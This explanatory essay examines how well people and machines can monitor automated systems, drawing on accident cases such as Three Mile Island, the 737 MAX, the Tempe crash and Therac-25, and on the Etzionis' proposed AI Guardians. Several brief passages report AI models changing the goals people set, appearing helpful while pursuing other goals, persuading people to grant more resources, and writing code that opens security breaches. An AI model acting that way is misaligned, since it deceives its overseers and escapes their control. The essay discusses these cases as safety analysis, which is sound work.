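In *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argue that much of the fear comes from confusing smarter machines with fully autonomous ones. They find it hard to see why driverless cars would unite to march on Washington. Released prisoners may do wrong because they follow desires that prison had restrained, but the Etzionis argue that machines have no desires to restrain.

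Oren Etzioni wrote in 2014 that the popular dystopian vision of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy," as UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reported. In a 2017 lecture at Stevens Institute of Technology, he said that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, doesn't even know when it has won. He suggested that people expect intelligence and autonomy to go together because they know intelligence best from other people, who are autonomous.

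Dietterich agrees that intelligence and autonomy are separate, but concludes that if a machine's autonomy comes from people, they should be careful about granting it. The four-premise argument doesn't depend on machines having desires, since the water tank overflows without any. The Etzionis' reassurance has also become less convincing as agents have begun to choose their own intermediate steps, because an agent can take a harmful step toward a harmless goal with no motive beyond that goal. Adewumi and colleagues go further and cite research in which advanced AI models changed the goals people had given them.

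The Etzionis' position on weapons is close to Dietterich's. They favor a pause in developing autonomous killing machines until countries agree on limits. They also propose "AI Guardians," separate programs that would keep other AI systems within set limits, because human supervisors often can't understand those systems or react fast enough. People would be able to shut down both the guardians and the systems they monitor. The Etzionis concede that nobody knows how to build a perfect guardian. They dispute the fear of machines with a will of their own, but they accept the case for independent monitoring.

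### From fault to disaster

Many dangerous faults end harmlessly by luck, which counts against the third premise. In 1984 a gas leak from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential, according to *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry by the sociologist Charles Perrow. That is a poor safety record, but none of the releases became another Bhopal, because a catastrophe also requires conditions such as wind blowing toward people who live nearby and have no warning. The premise should therefore be that an uncorrected error can cause severe harm, with a probability that depends on the surroundings.

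Another objection to the argument is that people cause many accidents that automation would prevent. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote in 2015 that existing technology could save many thousands of lives on the roads and in medicine, and Waymo's crash figures for its driverless taxis also support the objection. The Etzionis cite an experiment in which a robot sewed up a cut intestine better than human surgeons did.

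These are good reasons to choose automation over manual work, but the argument is about whether automation should have a monitor. In the intestine experiment, surgeons assisted the robot in 40% of the trials, so the result favors supervised automation. If the only practical choice is between an unmonitored machine and a more error-prone person, the machine may still be safer.

### The limits of monitoring

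The fourth premise is less important than it seems, because people can often prevent harm without catching the error that would have caused it. An overflow pipe near the top of the tank could carry away the surplus water even if nobody noticed that the gauge had jammed. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) consider it most effective to eliminate hazards or make them much less likely, for example by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one. Other measures limit the damage, such as lifeboats, which a ship's designers can provide without predicting every cause of sinking.

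A supervisor who isn't paying attention can make matters worse. FedScoop quotes the robotics researcher Hadas Kress-Gazit, who imagined a self-driving car telling its driver to take over because snow had degraded its sensors. The driver would then take control in the worst conditions, perhaps after an hour of doing nothing. Dietterich and Horvitz link airline accidents to misunderstandings when pilots took over from autopilots. Partial automation may be more dangerous than full automation if its designers leave the hardest situations to a person who isn't ready for them.

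The setting in which people use a system can also make monitoring impossible. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, described how police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events. They caught 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms, so 91% of the alarms were wrong. Dietterich thought a police force could cope with this by having people check every alarm, but that an officer could not do so if a body camera raised an alarm during a confrontation with someone believed to be armed. He concluded that nobody should deploy AI where the organization around it cannot be highly reliable. He also wanted AI systems to monitor the human team in turn, and to halt operations if they detected overconfidence or inattention.

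A capable system with harmful goals may be dangerous even when people monitor it. Wiener thought that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters, and that complete intelligence is incompatible with complete obedience. Adewumi and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI models appeared helpful while pursuing other goals, behavior that people might discover only after deployment.

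In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, Dietterich (2015) was more confident that people could keep such systems in check. He described a possible chain reaction in which machines design ever better machines. He thought the danger arose when a system gives autonomy and resources to the machines it has designed, and argued that people must limit those resources. To the objection that a "devious" system could persuade people to give it more, he replied that engineers easily set such limits on new systems every day. These limits work only if the system can't get around them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to write and run its own code can create security breaches that its developers did not foresee. Monitoring is therefore less dependable against a capable system with harmful goals than against a stuck gauge, which can't hide its fault or work around the monitor.

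### Perrow's normal accidents

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, Perrow developed a theory that some systems will eventually fail whatever their safeguards. These systems are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex if its parts can interact in ways that designers did not anticipate and operators cannot quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if a failure in one part spreads quickly to others, with little slack to delay or contain it. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can fill in for an absent teacher. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argued that in such a system, small failures will sooner or later combine to defeat the safeguards. He called the result a normal accident because he considered it inherent in the system, however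 rare.

Four failures combined at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the fourth involved a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have handled any one of them, but together they produced indications that were correct but misleading, and the operators made the situation worse by following their training. More than half of the core melted. The plant's monitoring had failed to prevent the accident, but Perrow thought the whole core could have melted without the insight of a fresh observer who arrived about two hours into it.

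Safeguards can also cause accidents. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan and stopped the flow of coolant, and the core partly melted. The publisher's description of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* notes that tests of a new safety system helped produce the Chernobyl meltdown. In *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, Perrow (2011) wrote that some systems are "just too dangerous to exist," and he wanted society to abandon, shrink or redesign the most dangerous ones.

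Dulac and colleagues reply that the only engineering remedy Perrow considers is redundancy, meaning backup equipment or procedures. They agree that redundancy adds complexity, but recommend monitoring, interlocks and simpler designs with looser connections. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes.

Dulac and colleagues are equally critical of the research on "high-reliability organizations" that Dietterich relied on in 2018. That research describes how aircraft carriers and air traffic controllers avoid accidents through habits such as studying near misses. Dulac and colleagues object that these operations are neither complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, so their success does not show that vigilance is enough for systems that are.

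Perrow himself came to see normal accidents as a small part of the problem. In 2011 he linked Fukushima to his theory, but the plant's operator later admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he then blamed both Fukushima and Chernobyl on management failures. He also recommended building systems from separate modules so that a failure in one would not spread, which is similar to Dulac and colleagues' advice.

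His theory still identifies a serious difficulty for monitoring. Tightly coupled systems need fast, centralized decisions, while complex systems need people close to the equipment who can make sense of small, unexpected failures. A monitor of a system that is both must act quickly and understand it deeply at the same time.

### When a monitor reduces the risk

A simple calculation shows how the objections fit together. Suppose an automatic controller has f dangerous faults a year that its own feedback cannot correct, and each will cause an accident unless a monitor intervenes. The monitor catches a share c of them in time, but also causes s accidents a year itself, through botched takeovers or added parts that break. There are f accidents a year without the monitor. With it, there are

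f × (1 − c) + s

The monitor therefore reduces accidents only if s is less than f × c. The figures below are illustrative.

| Case | Faults per year (f) | Share caught (c) | Accidents per year caused by the monitor (s) | Accidents per year without monitor | Accidents per year with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controller, effective monitor | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.011 |
| Ordinary controller, inattentive monitor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.091 |
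| Very simple device, effective monitor | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00101 |

The effective monitor reduces accidents at the ordinary controller from one every 10 years to about one every 91 years. The inattentive monitor barely helps, and a better controller with 0.05 faults a year and no monitor would be safer than the ordinary controller with an inattentive one. Adding a monitor to the very simple device makes accidents about ten times as frequent. If people doing the ordinary controller's job by hand caused 0.2 accidents a year, even unmonitored automation would halve that rate.

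A narrower version of the claim is true. Removing an effective independent monitor from a dangerous function makes severe accidents more likely if the function's own feedback can't correct the likely faults, its physical design doesn't contain them, and the monitor prevents more accidents than it causes. This applies to both water tanks and AI systems. If no monitor can act in time, the designers must meet Wiener's condition and be sure of the goal and the equipment before they switch the machine on. If they can't be sure, they should redesign the process so that a fault does less damage, or follow Perrow's advice and not build the machine.

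## How well can people monitor automated machines?

People who watch a machine that nearly always works tend to lose concentration and the skills needed to take over from it. They may therefore catch far fewer faults in time than the machine's designers assume. How many they catch also depends heavily on how the designers arrange the work.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on process plants and cockpits. Bainbridge observed that designers often automate because they consider operators unreliable, then leave operators the tasks the designers could not automate. These tasks include the rare, difficult cases, and automation has taken away the everyday work that would have prepared operators for them.

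An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. The judgment of when and how strongly to act deteriorates without use, so after a long time just monitoring, a former expert may control the plant like a novice. People usually take over because something has already gone wrong, which is when they most need this skill. If a reading then looks odd, the operator can't easily tell whether the fault or a clumsy correction caused it.

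Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process. Those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who rushes to the controls because of an alarm hasn't had this preparation, so the decision time in the response-time inequality has to include the time needed to build this picture.

Bainbridge also called the monitor's job "an impossible task." A computer may weigh more factors than a person can, and faster, so nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. A person can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If the owners installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, it is unclear whose judgment should win when the two disagree. An automatic controller can also hide a fault, such as a leak, by compensating for it until it no longer can. Alarms help, but someone has to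 notice when they fail. Grid operators in Ohio went more than an hour before the 2003 blackout without noticing that their alarms had failed.

In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of doctors at four Polish centers who had begun using AI to help them spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients. Afterward, in colonoscopies performed without AI, the figure was 22.4%. The drop is consistent with Bainbridge's prediction about lost skills, but the study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of it.

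### Watching for rare signals

During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for the blips of German submarines. They missed more blips the longer they watched, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the test Mackworth devised. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps, one each second, and had to report whenever it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times within about 20 minutes and then not at all for the next ten. Some participants did this for two hours.

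Accuracy at detecting signals fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. In later experiments with many kinds of signal, this decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happened in the first 15.

Bainbridge concluded from this research that people can't effectively watch a nearly unchanging source of information for more than about half an hour. This conclusion is stronger than Mackworth's figures justify, because an observer whose accuracy has fallen by a tenth is still useful. But Mackworth's participants had 24 signals an hour to look for, and people detect rarer signals less reliably. A plant operator may wait years for a particular failure, so the laboratory results probably understate the problem.

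Psychologists still disagree about what causes the decline. Many analyze it with signal detection theory, which separates an observer's ability to distinguish signals from background events from the observer's willingness to report a doubtful one. The ability, called sensitivity or d′, is

d′ = z(share of signals reported) − z(share of non-signals reported)

where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Two observers can miss the same number of signals for different reasons, as these made-up figures illustrate.

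| Observer | Signals reported | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the watch | 84% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Later, more reluctant to report | 69% | 7% | 2.0 |
| Later, less able to tell signals apart | 69% | 16% | 1.5 |

A manager could help the reluctant observer by making it clear that nobody will punish a false alarm, while the less sensitive observer needs a rest or a clearer signal. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the dispute back to 1963, when one pair of researchers found growing reluctance and another found falling sensitivity. They also discuss the simpler possibility that observers stop looking for stretches of time. This would reduce both correct reports and false alarms, and would be hard to distinguish statistically from a mixture of the other two causes.

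The remedies for this decline are less controversial. In Mackworth's tests, a half-hour break fully restored performance, and telling people how well they were doing also reduced the decline. Telling them to expect more signals at a certain time had no effect. A telephone call urging them to try harder sharply improved performance, but Klein and Feltmate attribute this to the interruption, because urging people to pay attention did not otherwise help.

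### Trusting a machine that rarely fails

Pilots and control-room staff usually have other work to do while they monitor a machine. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reproduced this situation with 40 people in a simple flight simulator. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed the same through four half-hour sessions for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

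After about 20 minutes, people with the steady routine caught only about a third of the failures, while people whose routine varied caught about four-fifths. When participants had nothing to do except monitor, they caught failures efficiently with either routine. The lapses therefore came from how people divided their attention, since someone with three jobs will sensibly neglect one that seems to run without help.

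A less attentive supervisor can cancel out the benefit of a better machine. Suppose a controller has 0.1 dangerous faults a year and its supervisor catches 82% of them, which leaves 0.018 accidents a year. An improved controller has half as many faults, but because it runs so smoothly, the supervisor pays less attention and catches only 33%. That leaves 0.034 accidents a year, nearly twice as many. For the system to become safer, the improved controller would need to have no more than about a quarter as many faults as the original. These catch rates come from one laboratory task, and a real supervisor's could be quite different.

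The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that both experts and beginners become complacent, and that simple practice does not prevent this.

### Accepting a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries had to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each, and parts of the picture were hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was correct and whether its source had finished its testing and training.

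People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to overconfident beginners, who know enough to trust AI but not enough to recognize its limits. However, the rates count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure reliance more than bias. Participants had also scored only 53% in practice, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

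In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those rounds include many in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the estimates are 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. Cadets also responded more than the public to how thoroughly the source of the advice had been tested, switching almost twice as often for a well-tested source.

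Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but their experiment can't establish that. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. West Point also selects its students, and fewer than half of those invited took part. Wrong advice still misled cadets in about one case in twelve, even though they could see enough to find the right answer themselves.

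Both groups also failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure may overstate distrust of AI, because it counts every failure to switch and appears to include people whose first answer already matched the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer. Neither experiment could test whether people overlook a danger because the machine raises no alarm, which is the main worry at a plant.

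The recent experiments are therefore consistent with the older finding that supervision is fallible, and they suggest that some groups supervise considerably better than others. Participants also had an advantage that many supervisors lack, because they formed their own opinion before they saw the machine's output.

### Three Mile Island

At Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators had plenty of time but misleading information. A relief valve opened to release pressure from the reactor's cooling system and then failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators believed it had closed, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

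During the accident at Three Mile Island, the reactor's emergency cooling started automatically and was working. But the operators monitoring it saw the water level rising in one tank, feared the system was filling up completely, and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission on the accident found that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the flow alone, even with a valve stuck open.

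Blaming only the operators would be unfair. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators couldn't suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind, and some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. In 1977 a relief valve had also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also interfered with the emergency cooling. No serious harm followed because the reactor was running at only 9% power and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. Engineers recognized the danger, but nobody passed the lesson on to other plants.

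In an overview archived by the NRC, the commission suggested that the designers had concentrated on large pipe breaks, which leave operators no time for significant action. They had neglected small, slowly developing leaks, even though a well-informed operator can make the most difference in those accidents.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The plane had larger engines than earlier 737s, which could push its nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which automatically tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

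On a Lion Air flight from Jakarta in October 2018, the sensor read about 20 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain repeatedly countered it with switches on the control column while the crew searched their handbook for an explanation. Then he handed control to the first officer, who countered less strongly, and the plane dived into the sea. The pilots had the authority to intervene and a pair of switches that would have disconnected the tail's motor, but they didn't know what was pushing the nose down. A different crew had met the same fault on the same plane the day before. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they disconnected the motor and landed safely.

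Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within about four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later criticized this assumption because Boeing had not accounted for the other warnings that the same faulty sensor would set off. The Lion Air pilots also had to deal with a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings.

By the time an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, Boeing and the FAA had told airlines how to respond if the plane's automation wrongly pushed the nose down. The crew disconnected the motor that moves the tail, as instructed. But the plane was flying so fast, with its engines still at takeoff power, that they couldn't turn the wheel for moving it by hand. They reconnected the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crew had better information, but too little time and no manual control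 that worked at that speed.

### The test car in Tempe

In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver behind the wheel. The NTSB found that the driver had been looking at a phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before impact.

Uber's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object, and failed to predict her path. It recognized the emergency with only 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for another second, partly to give the driver a chance to take over. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

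At 44 mph the car covered almost 20 meters a second. An alert driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard, slowing by 7 meters per second every second, would have needed about 57 meters to stop. To stop in time, the driver would have had to notice Herzberg about three seconds before the impact. Someone watching the road could have done so, but looking up with one second left was too late.

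The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and also faulted Uber for doing too little about drivers' complacency. Several months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but managers rarely checked the footage. Uber relied on one person to stay alert for hours in a car that usually drove well, although psychologists had known for decades that people do this badly.

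### Danzig's argument

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argued in a 2018 interview in Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* that a human in the loop is a much weaker safeguard than officials suppose. Missile crews and ship's captains rarely see the enemy directly. They rely on data that computers have collected and combined, so a person who approves an attack based on that data does not provide an independent check. It may also be too late to prevent a mistake by the time the decision reaches that person. Danzig expected ordinary error to be at least as important as malice, since even clever people have a limited understanding of such complex technology.

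Breaking Defense adds cases in which people and machines failed together, including two in 2003 when Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft. In the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, a minor sensor fault switched off the autopilot. The junior pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, and all 228 people aboard died.

Danzig's point about screens is persuasive when the machine controls everything its supervisor sees. It is less persuasive when the supervisor can check the machine another way, as an insulin-pump wearer can with a fingerstick test. The headline goes further than Danzig, who said only that "we can't rely on the human as much as we'd like to think." Danzig wanted designers to build in safeguards from the start, have outsiders look for weaknesses, and include automatic off switches. These measures would supplement human judgment without eliminating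 it.

### Making people better monitors

Critics of this pessimism can point to a fresh observer at Three Mile Island and the off-duty pilot on the earlier Lion Air flight, who both helped rescue a failing system. Neither had been running the controls when the trouble began. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that designers wrongly treat variable human behavior as a defect, when their procedures and machines would seldom work without it. Adding people does not fully solve the problem, because automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. After the Tempe crash, Uber went back to two people in each car and began monitoring their attention.

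Evidence on training is mixed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, while Kahn and colleagues find the cadets' results encouraging. The kind of training may matter. The National Academies describe an experiment in which participants practiced recognizing a signal over several hundred trials, until it took almost no effort. Their performance then stayed steady throughout the watch. Other studies found that people who trained with frequent signals later did better when signals were rare.

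Such drills work only for signals that a trainer can specify in advance. For unfamiliar faults, Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies on a simulator and letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. She noted that it is inconsistent to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to work out what to do when the instructions don't cover a situation.

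Supervisors can also practice on artificial faults. Airport X-ray machines insert fake images of weapons into pictures of real bags and then notify the screener that the weapon was fake. Bainbridge warned against making the automation itself fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. In one study she cites, a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer's too.

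Improving displays may cost less than improving the people who monitor them. The commission on Three Mile Island thought that a few inexpensive changes to the control room could have helped significantly, and the NRC later required plants to show directly whether relief valves were open. According to the National Academies, people generally detect audible signals more reliably than visible ones, and they do better still when a signal is both. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs make users check the machine's output independently. Simplistic explanations of that output can increase misplaced trust.

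Boeing used several of these measures to fix the 737 MAX. MCAS now compares both sensors and pushes the nose down only once each time the reading goes too high, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. With the new design, pilots have much less to do in the first few seconds. They must also train for an MCAS failure in a simulator.

Bainbridge thought that people could handle a failure if they had several minutes to work out what was happening. For somewhat faster failures, responses they had practiced until they could do them without thinking might give them more time. For failures within seconds, Bainbridge wanted an automated response, and advised against building a process without a reliable one if a failure would have unacceptable consequences.

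## Can machines monitor other machines?

Machines already monitor other machines in most industrial plants, and only machines are fast enough to catch failures that develop within seconds. They do this well when engineers know in advance which measurement indicates danger and what limit it must not cross. The monitor must also be independent of the equipment it checks, and the two can be less independent than they appear on a wiring diagram.

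### Simple safety devices

An interlock blocks an action unless some condition holds. A microwave oven can't heat with its door open, for example, because opening the door breaks the circuit.

A watchdog timer detects when a computer has stopped working. It counts down, and the software has to keep resetting it. If the program freezes, the timer reaches zero and a circuit restarts the computer or puts the machine into a safe state. A watchdog doesn't check whether the commands make sense. If the water tank's gauge jammed, the software would still run and keep resetting the timer while the tank filled to the rim.

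A dead-man's switch monitors the operator. A train driver has to keep a pedal or handle pressed, and the train brakes if the driver collapses. A heavy toolbox on the pedal defeats it, so many trains also require the driver to respond to a signal at intervals.

The simplest relief valve has a spring that holds it shut until the pressure in a vessel overcomes the spring. It needs no electricity or software, but it can rust shut or stick open, as the relief valve at Three Mile Island did.

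Many plants also have a separate safety system with its own sensors, logic and valves or breakers. When a measurement crosses a limit, this system trips the plant, forcing it into a safe state whatever the ordinary controller commands. A reactor's emergency shutdown works this way, as do the relays that disconnect overloaded power lines. Designers often install three sensors and have the system trip when any two read past the limit, so that one broken sensor can't cause a needless shutdown or prevent a necessary one.

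### Protection layers

Engineers call each safeguard a protection layer. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), a British guide that followed an explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London, sets three conditions that a layer must meet. It must be able to prevent the accident without help from other layers. It must be independent of those layers and of whatever started the problem. The company must also be able to check that the layer still works, which may require a realistic test.

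As in HSE's test for alarms, a high-level alarm counts as a layer of protection only when combined with a person who knows how to respond and a valve or pump that stops the flow.

In the guide's simplest method, two safeguards that share a sensor, an operator or a valve count as one. A more detailed method lets designers count part of the ordinary control system as a layer, but they may claim only a tenfold reduction in risk and must show that the layer is independent enough. Whether it is depends on what failed first. If the gauge sticks, the operator filling the tank may still respond to an alarm from another sensor, but if the operator forgot to stop the filling, designers can much less safely assume that the same person will respond to the alarm.

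### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by how rarely they fail. It has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a function that is seldom needed, such as an emergency shutdown, the measure is the average probability that it fails when needed. For a function in frequent or constant use, it is the rate of dangerous failures per hour. Intertek (2026), a testing company, gives these ranges:

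| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour of frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A SIL 1 trip may fail almost one time in ten, which is hardly better than the failure rate HSE usually assumes for an operator responding to an alarm. Ordinary control systems are assumed to be even less reliable. Under the British guide, a company must assume that a control system not built to safety standards fails dangerously at least once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, even if the company's records show a lower rate.

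A trip can break while it sits idle, and nobody finds out until someone tests it or needs it. Suppose it breaks λ times a year on average, and a test every T years finds and repairs any fault. A fault then lasts for half the interval between tests on average, so

probability of failure when needed ≈ λ × T / 2

A trip that breaks once in 50 years and is tested every year fails one time in a hundred (0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01), just short of SIL 2. If it is tested only every ten years, it fails about one time in ten.

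According to itemis, a software company, the figures for each level cover only random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay. Mistakes in the specification or software are present from the start, and nobody can meaningfully assign them a probability. For example, a trip with excellent hardware will still let the tank overflow if someone has set it to act at 5.1 m. The standard therefore also sets requirements for how engineers develop the system at each level.

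### Two safeguards and one gauge

If protection layers are independent, engineers can multiply their probabilities of failure:

accidents per year = demands per year × P(first layer fails) × P(second layer fails)

A demand is an event that would cause an accident if no layer stopped it. Suppose a tank has one demand every ten years. An operator who hears an alarm fails to stop it one time in ten, and an automatic trip fails one time in a hundred. The accident rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years.

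Now suppose the alarm and the trip both read the same gauge, and that in 2% of demands the gauge is stuck and disables them both. This is a common-cause failure, one fault that disables several safeguards at once. If the original failure figures cover everything except the gauge, the rate becomes

0.1 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0021 a year

That is about 20 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the gauge.

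| Arrangement | Accidents per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.1 | 10 years |
| Operator and trip, independent | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| Operator and trip, shared gauge | 0.0021 | 480 years |
| Shared gauge, trip ten times as reliable | 0.0020 | 500 years |
| Shared gauge, whose sticking causes half of all demands | 0.05 | 20 years |

Buying a trip that is ten times as reliable achieves almost nothing here. The last row is the most worrying because the tank's controller also uses the same gauge. When that gauge sticks, it starts the overflow and disables everything that should stop it.

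A second gauge helps, but less than it would if the two failed independently. If two independent gauges are each stuck in 2% of demands, both are stuck in only 0.04%. But two gauges of the same make in the same tank are exposed to the same dirt and the same maintenance crew. The IEC standard (IEC, 2010) includes a method for estimating how such shared causes affect hardware. In a simple version of the calculation, engineers assume that a fraction β of each gauge's failures affects both. With β at 10%, both gauges are stuck in 0.1 × 0.02 + (0.9 × 0.02)² = 0.23% of demands, almost six times as often as if they were independent. Gauges that work on different principles, such as a float and a radar, share fewer causes of failure.

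Companies don't always account for this. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven such calculations for British fuel tanks and found that they handled dependencies inconsistently. Some analysts had divided the event that starts an overflow into several steps and multiplied the probabilities as if the steps were independent, which could make overflows look unrealistically rare. Analysts appear to have tested how a different assumption would change the result in only one of the seven calculations, where they varied just one number.

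### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a Canadian radiation-therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how the machine lost the independent safeguards of an earlier model, the Therac-20. The Therac-20 had separate circuits that monitored the beam and mechanical interlocks that kept the machine safe. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer, AECL, relied more on software for these functions and chose not to duplicate all the hardware.

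The machine treated patients with either electrons or X-rays, and a turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. X-ray treatment used about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment, because the beam had to strike a target to produce X-rays, and a filter then absorbed much of their output. A beam of that strength was dangerous if the turntable was in the wrong position.

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electron within about eight seconds. One part of the software used the correction to position the turntable for electrons. Another part had already started setting the magnets, which took about eight seconds, and kept the X-ray settings. The software did not check whether the turntable position matched the magnet settings.

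The patient was due to receive 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second. The machine stopped itself, but only after three consecutive high readings, which took 0.3 seconds. Its display then showed an underdose because the radiation had saturated the detectors, causing them to read low. The operator was used to harmless stops and pressed the key to proceed. The patient died five months later. In April the same error caused an overdose in a second patient at the clinic, who died three weeks later.

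The Therac-20 had the same bug as the Therac-25. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that its fuses blew whenever a new class of students began using it, and traced this to the unusual ways they edited the treatment settings. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance.

In September 1985, after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, a consultant had recommended that AECL add a device independent of the computer to verify the turntable's position. AECL instead improved the switches that the software read, and claimed that this made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Its 1983 safety analysis had left out programming errors and gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy. Leveson and Turner found no justification for that number.

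The last accident, in Yakima, Washington, involved a different bug. The program counted its passes through a setup routine and skipped the turntable check whenever the counter was zero. The counter could not exceed 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator happened to press a button when the counter was zero, and the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position. This software interlock failed because of an error in the same program it was supposed to guard.

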